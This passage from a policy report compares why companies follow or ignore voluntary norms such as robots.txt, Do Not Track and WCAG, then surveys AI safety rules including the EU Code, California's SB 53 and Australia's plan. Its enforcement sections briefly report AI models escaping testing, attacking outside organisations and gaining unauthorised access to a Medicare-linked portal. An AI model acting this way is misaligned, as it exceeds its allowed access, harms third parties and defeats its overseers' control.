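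Companies disagree about whether the rule covers some of these visits. OpenAI and Perplexity say robots.txt may not apply when a person has requested the page, and Google takes a similar position in its documentation. Anthropic has promised that all three of its bots, including its fetcher, will obey the file. TollBit counts every request for a disallowed page as a breach, whatever the company's policy.

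Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests to more than 50 publishers' sites over 30 days, and that only 0.15% of these were for robots.txt. A crawler can read the file once and then follow it for thousands of pages, so the low share does not by itself show that the companies ignored it.

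### "Keep off the grass"

The publisher Ziff Davis sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, alleging among other things that GPTBot had ignored the publisher's robots.txt files. Ziff Davis argued that this broke an American law against getting around technical locks on copyrighted works. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim on 15 December 2025. He compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to a lawn.

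Ziff Davis tried to revise the claim to add that OpenAI had deliberately reconfigured its crawler to bypass the files. Three days later, in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Stein (2025) refused to allow the revision. He reasoned that even if the allegation was true, the files have an effect only when a crawler's maker chooses to follow them.

The ruling concerns one statute. Goldman notes in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* that American courts have still not settled whether ignoring robots.txt could count as trespass or break the anti-hacking law. Copying the pages may also infringe copyright, whatever the file contains. European law gives such instructions more weight. Companies may generally copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the owner has reserved the right, and for online material the reservation must be machine-readable. Companies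 that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also commit to following machine-readable preferences, according to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026).

Following robots.txt requires a burdensome change from AI companies, so the norm passes the first test better than it did with search engines. It partly passes the second, because a publisher can find GPTBot in its server records but can't find a bot disguised as a human reader or a company that buys the text from someone else's crawler. Its clearest failure in the United States is on the third test, because the file alone has not yet given publishers a reliable legal remedy.

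Some website owners now block crawlers instead of relying on them to obey robots.txt. In September 2026, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for more than 20% of web domains, began blocking training crawlers and page fetchers by default on pages with adverts, for sites new to its service. PPC Land also cites a Rutgers and Wharton study that found news publishers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic after disallowing AI crawlers in robots.txt. If the instruction caused that loss, publishers who use the norm lose traffic even when AI companies obey it.

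### The unfinished standard for AI preferences

The IETF set up a group in early 2025 to let websites state more precisely how others may use their content. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), a draft dated 19 August 2026, has two categories, AI training and search. A site could allow one and refuse the other. The group has removed disputed terms about AI output, and the draft carries a warning that it does not reflect consensus. The group had aimed to submit it for approval that August.

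No one would have to follow the vocabulary even if it were finished. Keller and Thomson leave each recipient "a choice whether to follow those preferences", and the group's charter, the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, excludes technical enforcement and the auditing of AI training.

On 30 October Kevin Kelley, who works on standards at Anthropic, submitted a simpler proposal, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. A site would refuse training by every participating company by adding one entry to robots.txt, instead of listing each crawler. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to support it, on different timetables, but Meta has not committed. The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, but Cooper thinks it could become the standard in practice because the companies behind it are so large.

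Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, called this "the antithesis" of the standards process and objected that the proposal treats training as permitted unless a publisher refuses. Abu-Fadel reports that Paul Bannister of Raptive, which works with publishers, called it "window dressing" because the four companies have not promised to stop buying text from other scrapers. The proposal also leaves out page fetching, the use that AI companies and publishers now disagree about most.

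### Bad wording or missing penalties?

Perhaps Do Not Track failed because nobody had defined compliance, in which case better enforcement of the same vague request would have produced lawsuits and little privacy. If a regulator had fined an advertiser in 2013 for ignoring the signal, the advertiser could have answered that no rule specified what it had to stop doing. Domino's made a similar argument about its website and lost, but a disability law already required the company to serve blind customers, whereas no general American law forbade tracking. According to a University of Oxford (2020) account, many news sites also depended on advertising, so a complete ban on tracking would have devastated their business.

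Weak enforcement may also have caused the vagueness. Advertisers could leave the W3C's talks without losing anything, so they had little reason to accept a definition that would cost them money. If legislation had seemed certain, they would have had more reason to stay and negotiate. Global Privacy Control does not show which problem mattered more, because California supplied a legal definition and a penalty together.

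Robots.txt is a better test because it states precisely which pages a named crawler should avoid. The instruction to GPTBot in the newspaper's file is unambiguous, so if Ziff Davis's allegation is true, clear wording was not enough. But the format is poorly suited to newer disputes. It covers which pages a crawler visits and has no standard way to limit what a company does with them afterwards. *terms.txt* describes it as a preference signal "being asked to do the work of a licensing system". A penalty for ignoring robots.txt would stop a training crawler from visiting a forbidden page, but a court would still have to decide whether the file applies to a chatbot that opens the page at a reader's request.

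## Under what conditions did these norms bind companies?

Companies faced no penalty for ignoring Do Not Track and little risk from ignoring robots.txt, and many ignored both. But nearly all online shops break the accessibility guidelines even though they face penalties for inaccessible websites. Penalties therefore explain only part of why some norms worked and others failed. A fuller explanation has to fit all seven norms in the table below.

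The compliance figures come from very different samples, so they are hard to compare. In coordinated disclosure, vendors met Project Zero's deadlines for 96.9% of flaws, but most of those vendors were large companies with experienced security staff. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) checked 491 makers of internet-connected consumer devices and found that only 40.5% gave researchers any way to report a flaw.

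| Norm | Who wrote it | Who paid | What a breach looks like | Who can act against it | What a breach costs | How well companies comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web accessibility (WCAG) | A W3C group that included companies | W3C members; governments at the start | Text with too little contrast, or an image without a description | Regulators, public buyers, disabled people and their associations | Legal fees and a court order; €500 a day in Carrefour's case | Poorly: 95.9% of popular home pages had a detectable error in 2026 |
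| Copyleft (GPL) | Richard Stallman and the Free Software Foundation | Donors and volunteers | A product sold without its complete source code | Copyright owners, and perhaps buyers | A halt to sales, damages, release of the code | No reliable rate exists |
| Recombinant DNA rules | Biologists and the NIH | US taxpayers | An experiment begun without approval | The NIH, if it funds the institution; the city, in Cambridge | Loss of grants; in Cambridge, a fine or closure | About half of the companies in the field had registered a committee by 1987 |
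| DNA synthesis screening | Suppliers, then governments and nonprofits | Suppliers, taxpayers and charitable donors | A dangerous sequence shipped without proper checks | In the US, hardly anyone before October 2027 | Bad publicity and possible liability; later, the loss of publicly funded customers | Most large suppliers screen, but 36 of 38 were willing to supply DNA related to 1918 influenza in a test |
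| Coordinated disclosure | Researchers, CERT/CC and Google | The US government, Google and volunteers | A flaw still open at the deadline | Any finder, by publishing | Bad publicity and attacks on customers | Very well among vendors that Google's team examined; 40.5% of device makers accept reports |
| Do Not Track | A W3C group of advertisers, browser makers and privacy advocates | W3C members | Tracking a person who sent the signal | Nobody, unless the company had promised to obey | Nothing | Hardly at all |
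| robots.txt | Martijn Koster, later the IETF | Volunteers and their employers | A crawler fetching a forbidden page | Site owners, by blocking it; in Europe, some copyright holders | Loss of access, if the owner recognises the crawler | Well among search engines; about 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached forbidden pages in early 2026 |

Five conditions might explain these results: an outsider can check compliance, someone outside the industry can act against a breach, the norm's backers control something the company needs, companies helped to write the norm, or complying costs less than the likely penalty. Some of these are already part of the definition of binding. To avoid a circular argument, we have to compare how much companies actually comply when each condition holds and when it doesn't.

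### Who can check, and who can act

Easy checking doesn't guarantee that companies will comply with a norm. It does seem necessary for changing the behaviour of a reluctant company, since nobody can penalise a breach they cannot find. Anyone can measure the contrast of a web page, and a publisher can find a named crawler in its server records, yet companies often breach both norms. Compliance is much better for security flaws, where the finder can easily test whether the vendor's patch works. Proving a GPL breach takes a purchase and some skilled work. Outsiders can seldom see what happens in a company's laboratory, whether a DNA supplier reviewed an order, or what an advertiser does with its data.

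The cases are better separated by whether someone had the power to act against a company that ignored the norm. Disabled customers can sue over an inaccessible website, programmers can sue over misuse of their code, and a security researcher can publish a flaw. The NIH could withdraw a university's grants but had no such power over a privately funded company. Nobody could punish advertisers for ignoring Do Not Track, and an American publisher still has no reliable legal claim against a company that ignores its robots.txt file. The closest comparison is between Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control, which send much the same kind of signal, but California has made companies pay for ignoring Global Privacy Control.

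DNA screening fits this pattern badly. Most large suppliers have checked orders for years, although no outsider could punish them for stopping. Grabs, Auld and Cashore, in *Private regulation, public policy, and the perils of adverse ontological selection*, review several explanations for such behaviour, including "club theory", in which firms accept costs beyond those the law imposes in order to share the club's good reputation. That describes the suppliers' consortium well, but the club cannot bind suppliers outside it. Outside power therefore seems unnecessary when companies are willing, though close to indispensable for binding the rest.

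Control of something companies value can substitute for legal power. The GPL's authors own code that manufacturers want, the NIH has money, and the finder of a flaw decides when to publish it. Governments used their purchasing to promote accessibility and will soon use it to promote DNA screening. The W3C had nothing comparable to withhold from advertisers. Publishers own text that AI companies want, but crawlers can copy it without permission unless they are blocked, which Cloudflare can do for many sites at once. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare has told crawler operators that losing trusted status across its network would be "a deterrent with teeth".

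Apart from DNA screening, companies rarely took on a substantial cost unless an outsider had legal power over them or controlled something they needed. No single kind of leverage is necessary, however. For example, a court ordered Carrefour to repair its website even though the company needs nothing from the W3C.

### Companies on the committee

Companies' participation in writing a norm was neither necessary nor sufficient for compliance. Companies helped write WCAG and Do Not Track, but compliance with both is poor. DNA suppliers wrote their own screening protocol and mostly follow it. Stallman wrote the GPL without asking manufacturers' permission, university biologists wrote most of the recombinant DNA rules, and a single researcher, Rain Forest Puppy, wrote a disclosure policy. Koster proposed robots.txt as an individual, and search companies followed it.

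Industry participation can still improve a standard. Berman, in *Industry, Regulatory Capture and Transnational Standard Setting*, explains that regulators turn to industry because they lack the expertise to write complex standards that change quickly. The danger is capture, in which industry bends the rules to its own advantage. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) adds the practical concern that a large corporation can pay employees to work on standards full time, while small firms and public-interest groups usually cannot.

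### The price of a breach

The best predictor of compliance is whether a company would lose more by breaking a norm than by following it. A company usually loses less by publishing source code than by halting sales, less by patching a flaw than from attacks on its customers, and less by accepting Cambridge's inspections than by having its laboratory closed. Advertisers that received Do Not Track signals, and many companies that run AI crawlers, lose more by complying than by ignoring the norm.

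This explanation fits so well partly because reputation is hard to measure. One can always assume that the companies that complied feared bad publicity and the rest didn't. DNA screening has this problem because nobody can say how much a supplier expects to lose from a scandal that has never happened. The explanation is more informative when the penalty is a fine, a lost contract or a halt to sales, because an outsider can estimate its size.

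Web accessibility is the strongest evidence that a clear rule with legal backing is not enough to bind companies. Most companies are unlikely to be caught breaking it. Suppose a shop would have to spend €30,000 a year to keep its website accessible, and a lawsuit would cost it €100,000. If 2% of such shops are sued each year, the expected cost of doing nothing is €2,000 a year. A shop that considered only money would wait until the yearly risk of a suit passed 30%. These figures are invented, but the real ones probably also favor waiting, because there are millions of websites and few people to enforce the rules.

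A British law on connected devices gives some idea of how a legal duty changes behaviour. Since April 2024 it has required manufacturers to publish a way to report flaws and to say when the reporter can expect a response. Panesar, Neve and their co-authors found that the share of manufacturers worldwide that accepted reports rose from 24.0% in 2023 to 35.6% in 2024 and 40.5% in 2025. The list of manufacturers changes each year, so changes at individual firms are better evidence. Between the last two surveys, 34 manufacturers improved their grade on a test based on the British requirements and five got worse. Some of the new policies mentioned the law by name. But only 27.7% of the full list passed the whole test, even though a web page and a monitored inbox cost very little.

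Results were better at three British retailers, where every popular brand that Panesar and colleagues sampled had a disclosure policy. Well-known brands may be more careful to begin with, but the British law also makes retailers responsible for the devices they stock. A regulator can watch a few large retailers much more easily than hundreds of manufacturers abroad, so a breach is more likely to have consequences.

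### Three theories of private regulation

Political scientists have studied private rules mostly in forestry, farming, labour rights and product standards. Their theories address different questions, and each fits some of the seven cases better than others.

In *Governance Triangle*, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal list four "competencies" that a regulator needs: expertise, operational capacity, independence and representativeness. They place private schemes in a triangle whose corners are states, firms and nongovernmental organisations. Most schemes involve only one of these types of actor and therefore lack some of the four competencies. In DNA screening, for example, the suppliers had expertise and the staff to check orders, but they were not independent. Public agencies had to plan verification, and nonprofits had to build free tools. The W3C had expertise and a fairly representative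 committee but could not enforce WCAG, so legislators and courts did.

The same theory is less able to explain the GPL, which one kind of actor wrote and enforced for decades. Abbott and Snidal could reply that the licence always had the backing of the courts, and it would be weak without copyright law, but no legislature had to approve it or give the Free Software Foundation a role. Do Not Track poses the opposite problem, because firms and privacy groups both took part and governments encouraged the talks, yet companies ignored the resulting signal. The theory's account of bargaining explains this failure better. It holds that the parties pursue their own interests with unequal power, so the outcome may not serve the public. In this case, advertisers had more power because they held the data and could leave the talks.

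Abbott and Snidal recommend that public bodies support and steer private schemes, an approach they call "orchestration". They developed the idea for international organisations in *International regulation without international government* (2010). The European Commission did something similar with its accessibility standard, EN 301 549.

Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli study who wins inside standards bodies. *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) summarises their findings, which draw on surveys of more than 2,000 firms and over 200 interviews. They studied the body that writes international accounting rules and two bodies, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, that together produce 85% of international product standards. Those who heard about a proposal early and took a united position won, and a country's economic power did not decide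 the outcome. Early information and unity depended on how well national institutions passed on information and reconciled differences at home. American interests therefore tended to win in accounting, and European interests in product standards.

In the Do Not Track talks, advertisers spoke largely through one alliance, but this unity gave them something closer to a veto than to control. The case also does not fit Büthe and Mattli's larger claim that once a dominant private body develops a standard, "it becomes the global rule". The W3C was the obvious place to write a standard for web browsers, but hardly anyone followed its Do Not Track standard.

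Grabs and colleagues discuss a distinction from game theory that helps explain why. In a coordination problem, everyone gains from using the same rule, such as a standard screw size, so companies mostly follow it without enforcement. In a cooperation problem, each company gains by breaking the rule while others keep it. Many product standards are closer to coordination problems, while Do Not Track was plainly a cooperation problem. Robots.txt was close to a coordination problem for search engines but is closer to a cooperation problem for AI companies.

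Bernstein and Cashore (2007), in *Can non-state global governance be legitimate?*, examine how rules without a state behind them gain authority. They study certification, such as labels for sustainably grown timber, in which buyers reward producers that pass an inspection. They argue that self-interested calculation alone cannot explain lasting support, and that companies must come to accept the shared rule as "appropriate and justified".

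Levin, Cashore and Koppell (2009) describe the three phases of this process in *Can Non-State Certification Systems Bolster State-Centered Efforts to Promote Sustainable Development*. At first the scheme attracts early movers, companies that critics have shamed, and companies that already meet many of its criteria. To win over the rest, it usually has to relax its standards, or the industry may create a weaker rival. In the last phase, companies and campaigners treat the scheme as the proper place to settle disputes.

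Coordinated disclosure shows the shift in attitude that Bernstein and Cashore describe. Vendors that once threatened researchers now pay them, and many would probably be embarrassed to return to threats. The early history of DNA screening partly fits Bernstein and Cashore's account. Careful suppliers joined first and two large firms proposed a cheaper rival, but the stricter rule won within months. WCAG is harder to explain, because companies broadly accept its authority and breach it anyway, often through neglect. Acceptance can also fade. According to PPC Land, in December 2025 OpenAI removed a statement that its page fetcher complied with robots.txt. The three phases describe how a rule gains authority, so they don't help much in explaining how robots.txt lost some of its authority.

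### What seven cases can establish

Seven cases cannot show what caused companies to comply. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and seven norms can cover at most seven of those combinations. The norms also differ in age, industry and country, and two came from the same organisation. The cases can still refute sweeping claims. Do Not Track, for example, shows that companies do not follow every standard they help to write. Changes within a single case are better evidence of a cause, but several conditions usually change at once, as when California gave a privacy signal both a legal definition and a penalty.

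The objection that companies would have complied anyway is strong for search engines, Biogen and the first DNA suppliers. It is weaker where a company resisted and then complied, as several sellers of GPL software did. Such cases are few, however, and the best-documented ones ended in court.

Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* (2025) provides another test by listing how long vendors took to fix individual security flaws. Adobe fixed its seven in 12 to 66 days, so Project Zero's 90-day deadline may have made no difference. Microsoft fixed 12 flaws in 75 to 103 days. Seven of them went past day 90, but none went past day 104, when the grace period ends. Microsoft seems to have been working to the deadline, though its monthly release schedule may explain some of the bunching. Three flaws in BigWave, a component of Google's own Pixel phones, took about 200 days, so the deadline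 evidently had less effect on a team within Project Zero's own company.

The choice of cases also favours norms that people remember, even among those that failed. A fairer study would start with every standard that bodies such as the W3C and the IETF proposed in a given year, including abandoned drafts, and track how companies responded to each. It might show that many clear and enforceable norms failed for ordinary reasons, such as an editor changing jobs or a grant running out.

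## Which AI safety standards are written outside the frontier labs, and what force do they have?

Most of the safety rules that outsiders have written for frontier labs took effect in 2025 or 2026, so nobody can yet measure compliance as WebAIM does for websites. The rules differ greatly in what they require and what a lab risks by ignoring them. The European Union's rules are the most detailed and carry the largest fines.

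### Who wrote the European code

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of harm large enough to affect society as a whole. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act gives little detail about how to do this. Legislators expected European standards to supply the detail eventually and provided for a code of practice in the meantime.

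The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, appointed 13 independent experts to write the code and required them to have no financial interest in the developers. The experts responsible for the safety rules included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. According to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including academics, civil society groups and the developers. Participants commented on drafts, but the experts decided what to change. A lab therefore had no formal way to hold up the text, whereas a W3C member can at least delay a standard by objecting.

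The labs still had better access than most participants. The AI Office held separate workshops for model developers, and in April 2025 two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave the companies an unfair advantage. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quotes a letter in which members of the European Parliament made a similar complaint. Most developers had reportedly received the full final draft, but nobody had consulted Parliament on significant changes to it. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, called the final version overly prescriptive, so the companies evidently had not removed everything they disliked.

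### From 16 safety commitments to ten

The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version on 10 July 2025 (*EU AI Act unpacked #26*, a 2025 guide by the law firm Freshfields). The work took a little over nine months from the first meeting, compared with almost eight years for WCAG 2.0.

In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the experts wrote that they had mainly streamlined, clarified and simplified the text, but some changes were more substantial. Earlier drafts required every developer of a powerful model to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, while the third draft moved it to a list of risks that developers might consider.

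The third draft had 16 commitments for the most powerful models, and the final version has ten. Much of the reduction came from merging commitments. For example, outside assessment had its own commitment in the third draft but moved to an appendix in the final version. A lab must still use outside evaluators unless its model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or it searched early and found nobody qualified.

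### One model under the safety chapter

A lab that plans to sell a model in Europe must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model's training will pass the Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If the lab has signed the Code, it then has four weeks to complete a safety and security framework. It must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five working days of approving the framework.

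The lab has to assess at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model. It must also look for others, such as threats to fundamental rights. For each danger, the lab defines levels of risk, usually by what the model can do, and sets out the protections it expects to need at each level. It then tests the model and decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for error. If the risk is too high, the lab must add protections, restrict the model or keep it off the market. It must normally send the AI Office a report on its tests and reasoning by the release date.

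After release, the lab must report serious incidents. Its first report is due within two days if the model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days if there was a serious security breach, and ten days if there was a death.

Much of this resembles the frameworks that labs had already published, and the Code shares their main weakness, which is that the lab still decides where its risk levels begin and what counts as acceptable. Two labs could set different thresholds for biological weapons, release equally capable models with very different safeguards, and both claim to comply. The Code has no fixed number like the 4.5 to 1 contrast ratio, but in 2025 there was no agreed way to measure how much a model helps a would-be attacker, and a number chosen then might already be wrong. The Code also requires the lab to justify its choices to a regulator that can read the whole framework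 and ask questions about it, which a purely voluntary framework does not.

### Signing and refusing

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list, nor are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the EU AI Act.

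Meta refused to sign the Code, but it still has the same duties under the Act and must show in some other way that it meets them. Signatories can use the Code as an accepted way of demonstrating compliance. Unlike a recognised accessibility standard, however, the Code gives no presumption of conformity, and the Commission can still find that a signatory fell short.

Signing has other advantages. The Commission may take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently. By not signing, Meta gave up the influence the taskforce offers over how officials interpret the text.

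### Fines and the first investigations

The Commission could not enforce the Act's duties for new general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after those duties took effect. It can now demand documents, test a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab with a worldwide annual turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, more than 3,000 times what Carrefour would owe for missing its accessibility deadline by a full year. The Commission is not known to have fined any lab so far.

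Two incidents from the summer of 2026 may become the first test of these powers. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October, partly to learn whether the attacks had affected any EU-based organisation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies.

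The legal basis is uncertain, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied to the incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat them as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Code gives this view some support, since its signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, but a voluntary code cannot extend the law. If the exemption covers these tests, the Commission may be unable to fine a lab whose model attacks outsiders before the lab has sold it.

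### California makes labs follow their own frameworks

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations (Inside Global Tech, *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation*, 2025). This threshold is ten times the EU's. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

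The framework must describe how the lab governs itself, reduces risks, secures its models and uses outside standards. It must also cover the risks of models the lab uses only internally, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Covering internal use could matter in cases like the summer's escapes, where the EU's powers are in doubt.

According to the California State Assembly's analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for a lab's framework, but the law does hold a lab to whatever it publishes, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out. Each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold and a much smaller share for the largest labs.

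SB 53's duty to describe the use of outside standards is weak. A lab could apparently satisfy it by saying that it considered a standard and followed only part of it. California's earlier Do Not Track law had a similar flaw, since a website could comply by disclosing that it ignored the signal. SB 53 is stricter because every large lab must have a framework, but it also gives lawyers a reason to keep the framework's promises vague, so that a breach is harder to prove.

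Supporters and critics of SB 53 disagree about how well the state can check compliance. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53. They describe a division of labour in which labs design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. They value the law mainly for the evidence it will generate. They argue that AI changes so quickly that a detailed rule might entrench the wrong policy, but that waiting could leave the public exposed. Important choices remain, including how detailed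 a framework must be and which incident reports deserve attention first.

ARI has the stronger case on verification for now. Labs must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and they regularly send it summaries of their internal risk assessments. But the law does not require an independent audit, so the state depends heavily on what labs choose to tell it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves conclude that California needs stronger outside evaluation and better information about serious incidents.

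New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus in American states and abroad that labs should implement and publish safety frameworks. This is easier to agree on than what the frameworks should contain.

### The formal standards bodies

Official standards organisations could supply more exact requirements, but their main AI standards do not cover the dangers specific to frontier models. CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's three official standards organisations, have a joint AI committee, JTC 21. In 2023 the European Commission asked them to produce standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality and cybersecurity, by April 2025.

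The committee missed that date by a wide margin. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, such as letting small groups finish the most delayed drafts, and aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. The following month the Commission proposed postponing the legal duties that depend on them, in some cases by more than a year. The delay gained time for companies, many of which had seats on the committee. But the slow pace also has innocent explanations, since the subject was new and the members had to reach consensus across dozens of countries.

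JTC 21's standards are for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps to diagnose patients. A lab that sells such a system will have to comply with the law they support. But the standards will not define when a general-purpose model is too dangerous to release, so they will not replace the Code.

The best-known international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, dates from December 2023. It requires an organisation to assign responsibility for its work on AI, assess the effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct faults. It is a process standard, and an outside firm can certify that a company follows it. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. The certificate shows that the company has a system for managing risks, but not that any particular model is safe, because the standard sets no limit on what a model may be able to do.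 A lab that fails its audit may lose the certificate, and perhaps some corporate customers who ask for one. Certification probably costs a large lab little compared with the business it attracts, as with the developers who adopted LEED for their buildings.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and told it to focus on voluntary standards and on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with labs, and its 2025 mission gave it no power to fine a lab or stop a release. Its guidance could still gain some force through California's SB 53, which requires a lab to follow a CAISI guideline if the lab's framework says it does.

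### Australia's plan

Australia intends to write its requirements into law. In July 2026 the government announced a set of Australian Standards for AI, which build on its earlier expectations for data centres (Prime Minister of Australia, *AI in Australia's interests*). On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said new legislation would also set safety and security standards for frontier labs operating in the country. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that a new regulator would enforce them with significant penalties.

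*AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) sets out the plan's six duties. Labs would have to identify and manage serious risks, keep their models secure during development and use, submit them to independent evaluation, notify the government quickly of significant incidents, publish a safety framework, and update their practices as standards change. Several of these duties overlap with the European Code, but Australia would apply them to every frontier lab operating in the country, and a lab could not avoid them by declining to sign.

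In June, an OpenAI model prompted the change by gaining unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that OpenAI later cooperated well, but that the timing and method of its first disclosure were inadequate. The government accepted all 18 recommendations, which include considering compulsory incident reports with deadlines and criminal penalties for the worst breaches.

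None of this binds a lab yet, and there is no bill. Mills expects legislation in early 2027, but EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported that the government had set no date for introducing it. Nobody has announced the size of the penalties.

The review also recommends encouraging frontier labs to set up research and training in Australia, to "maximise leverage" over them. A lab with staff and data centres in the country would have more to lose from breaking its rules, but the government would also find it harder to resist a lab that threatened to leave. EconoTimes notes that the government hopes the new framework will attract investment. Cambridge faced a similar risk when it imposed inspections on biotechnology firms, but the firms came anyway because they wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. It is less clear what Australia has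 that a frontier lab could not find elsewhere.

### Paris and Dumfries House

Two recent declarations require less. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A lab can therefore decide for itself that outside testing is inappropriate. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

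The Dumfries House Principles followed in December, after King Charles invited technology companies and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland. The parties negotiated the Ditchley Foundation's ten principles for about two months. According to LaCasse, they mainly aim to protect the environment and ensure that AI serves people, and signatories also promise to keep humans in control of AI systems. Google signed these principles although it had not joined the Paris Call. The simplest explanation is that signing them commits a company to less, but Google has not said so, and the King's personal involvement may also have helped.

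Neither declaration has a known penalty for signatories that break it. An open breach might embarrass a signatory, but even the Federal Trade Commission would struggle to prove that a company's failure to be "human-centred" had deceived anyone.

### Who has the seats and the expertise

Companies hold most of the seats on JTC 21. In *Bias Baked In*, published in January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of the committee and found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% for civil society groups. Microsoft and IBM each had four members. The campaign group opposes corporate lobbying, so it had a reason to look for this result, and a count of members does not measure influence. National standards bodies cast the formal votes, and some consultancies may favour strict rules because they sell help with compliance. Still, companies can more easily spare the staff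 time that drafting takes.

The 13 experts who wrote the Code of Practice were more independent, but they still needed the labs' knowledge. Three labs now plan to pool that knowledge in their own standards authority. Governments have tried to catch up by borrowing people, and the Australian review suggests exchanging staff with frontier labs. An official who spends a year at a lab would learn how it tests its models, but might also hope to work there later.

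Staff already move between these groups. *Trust but Verify* discloses that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, has since joined Anthropic, and that Dean Ball, one of its advisers, has joined OpenAI. Both companies are subject to the law the report discusses. Another writer, Michael Chen, went to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the labs' incident reports. He can read those reports critically, but the state will need many more people like him, and the labs can usually pay them better.

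## Can a standards body founded by the labs bind them?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to pool their expertise in a body provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (24 September 2026). It would be a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that sets and enforces rules for its own members. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA relies on powers from Congress to bind brokers, and the labs' body would have none of those powers.

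### From a federal plan to a private one

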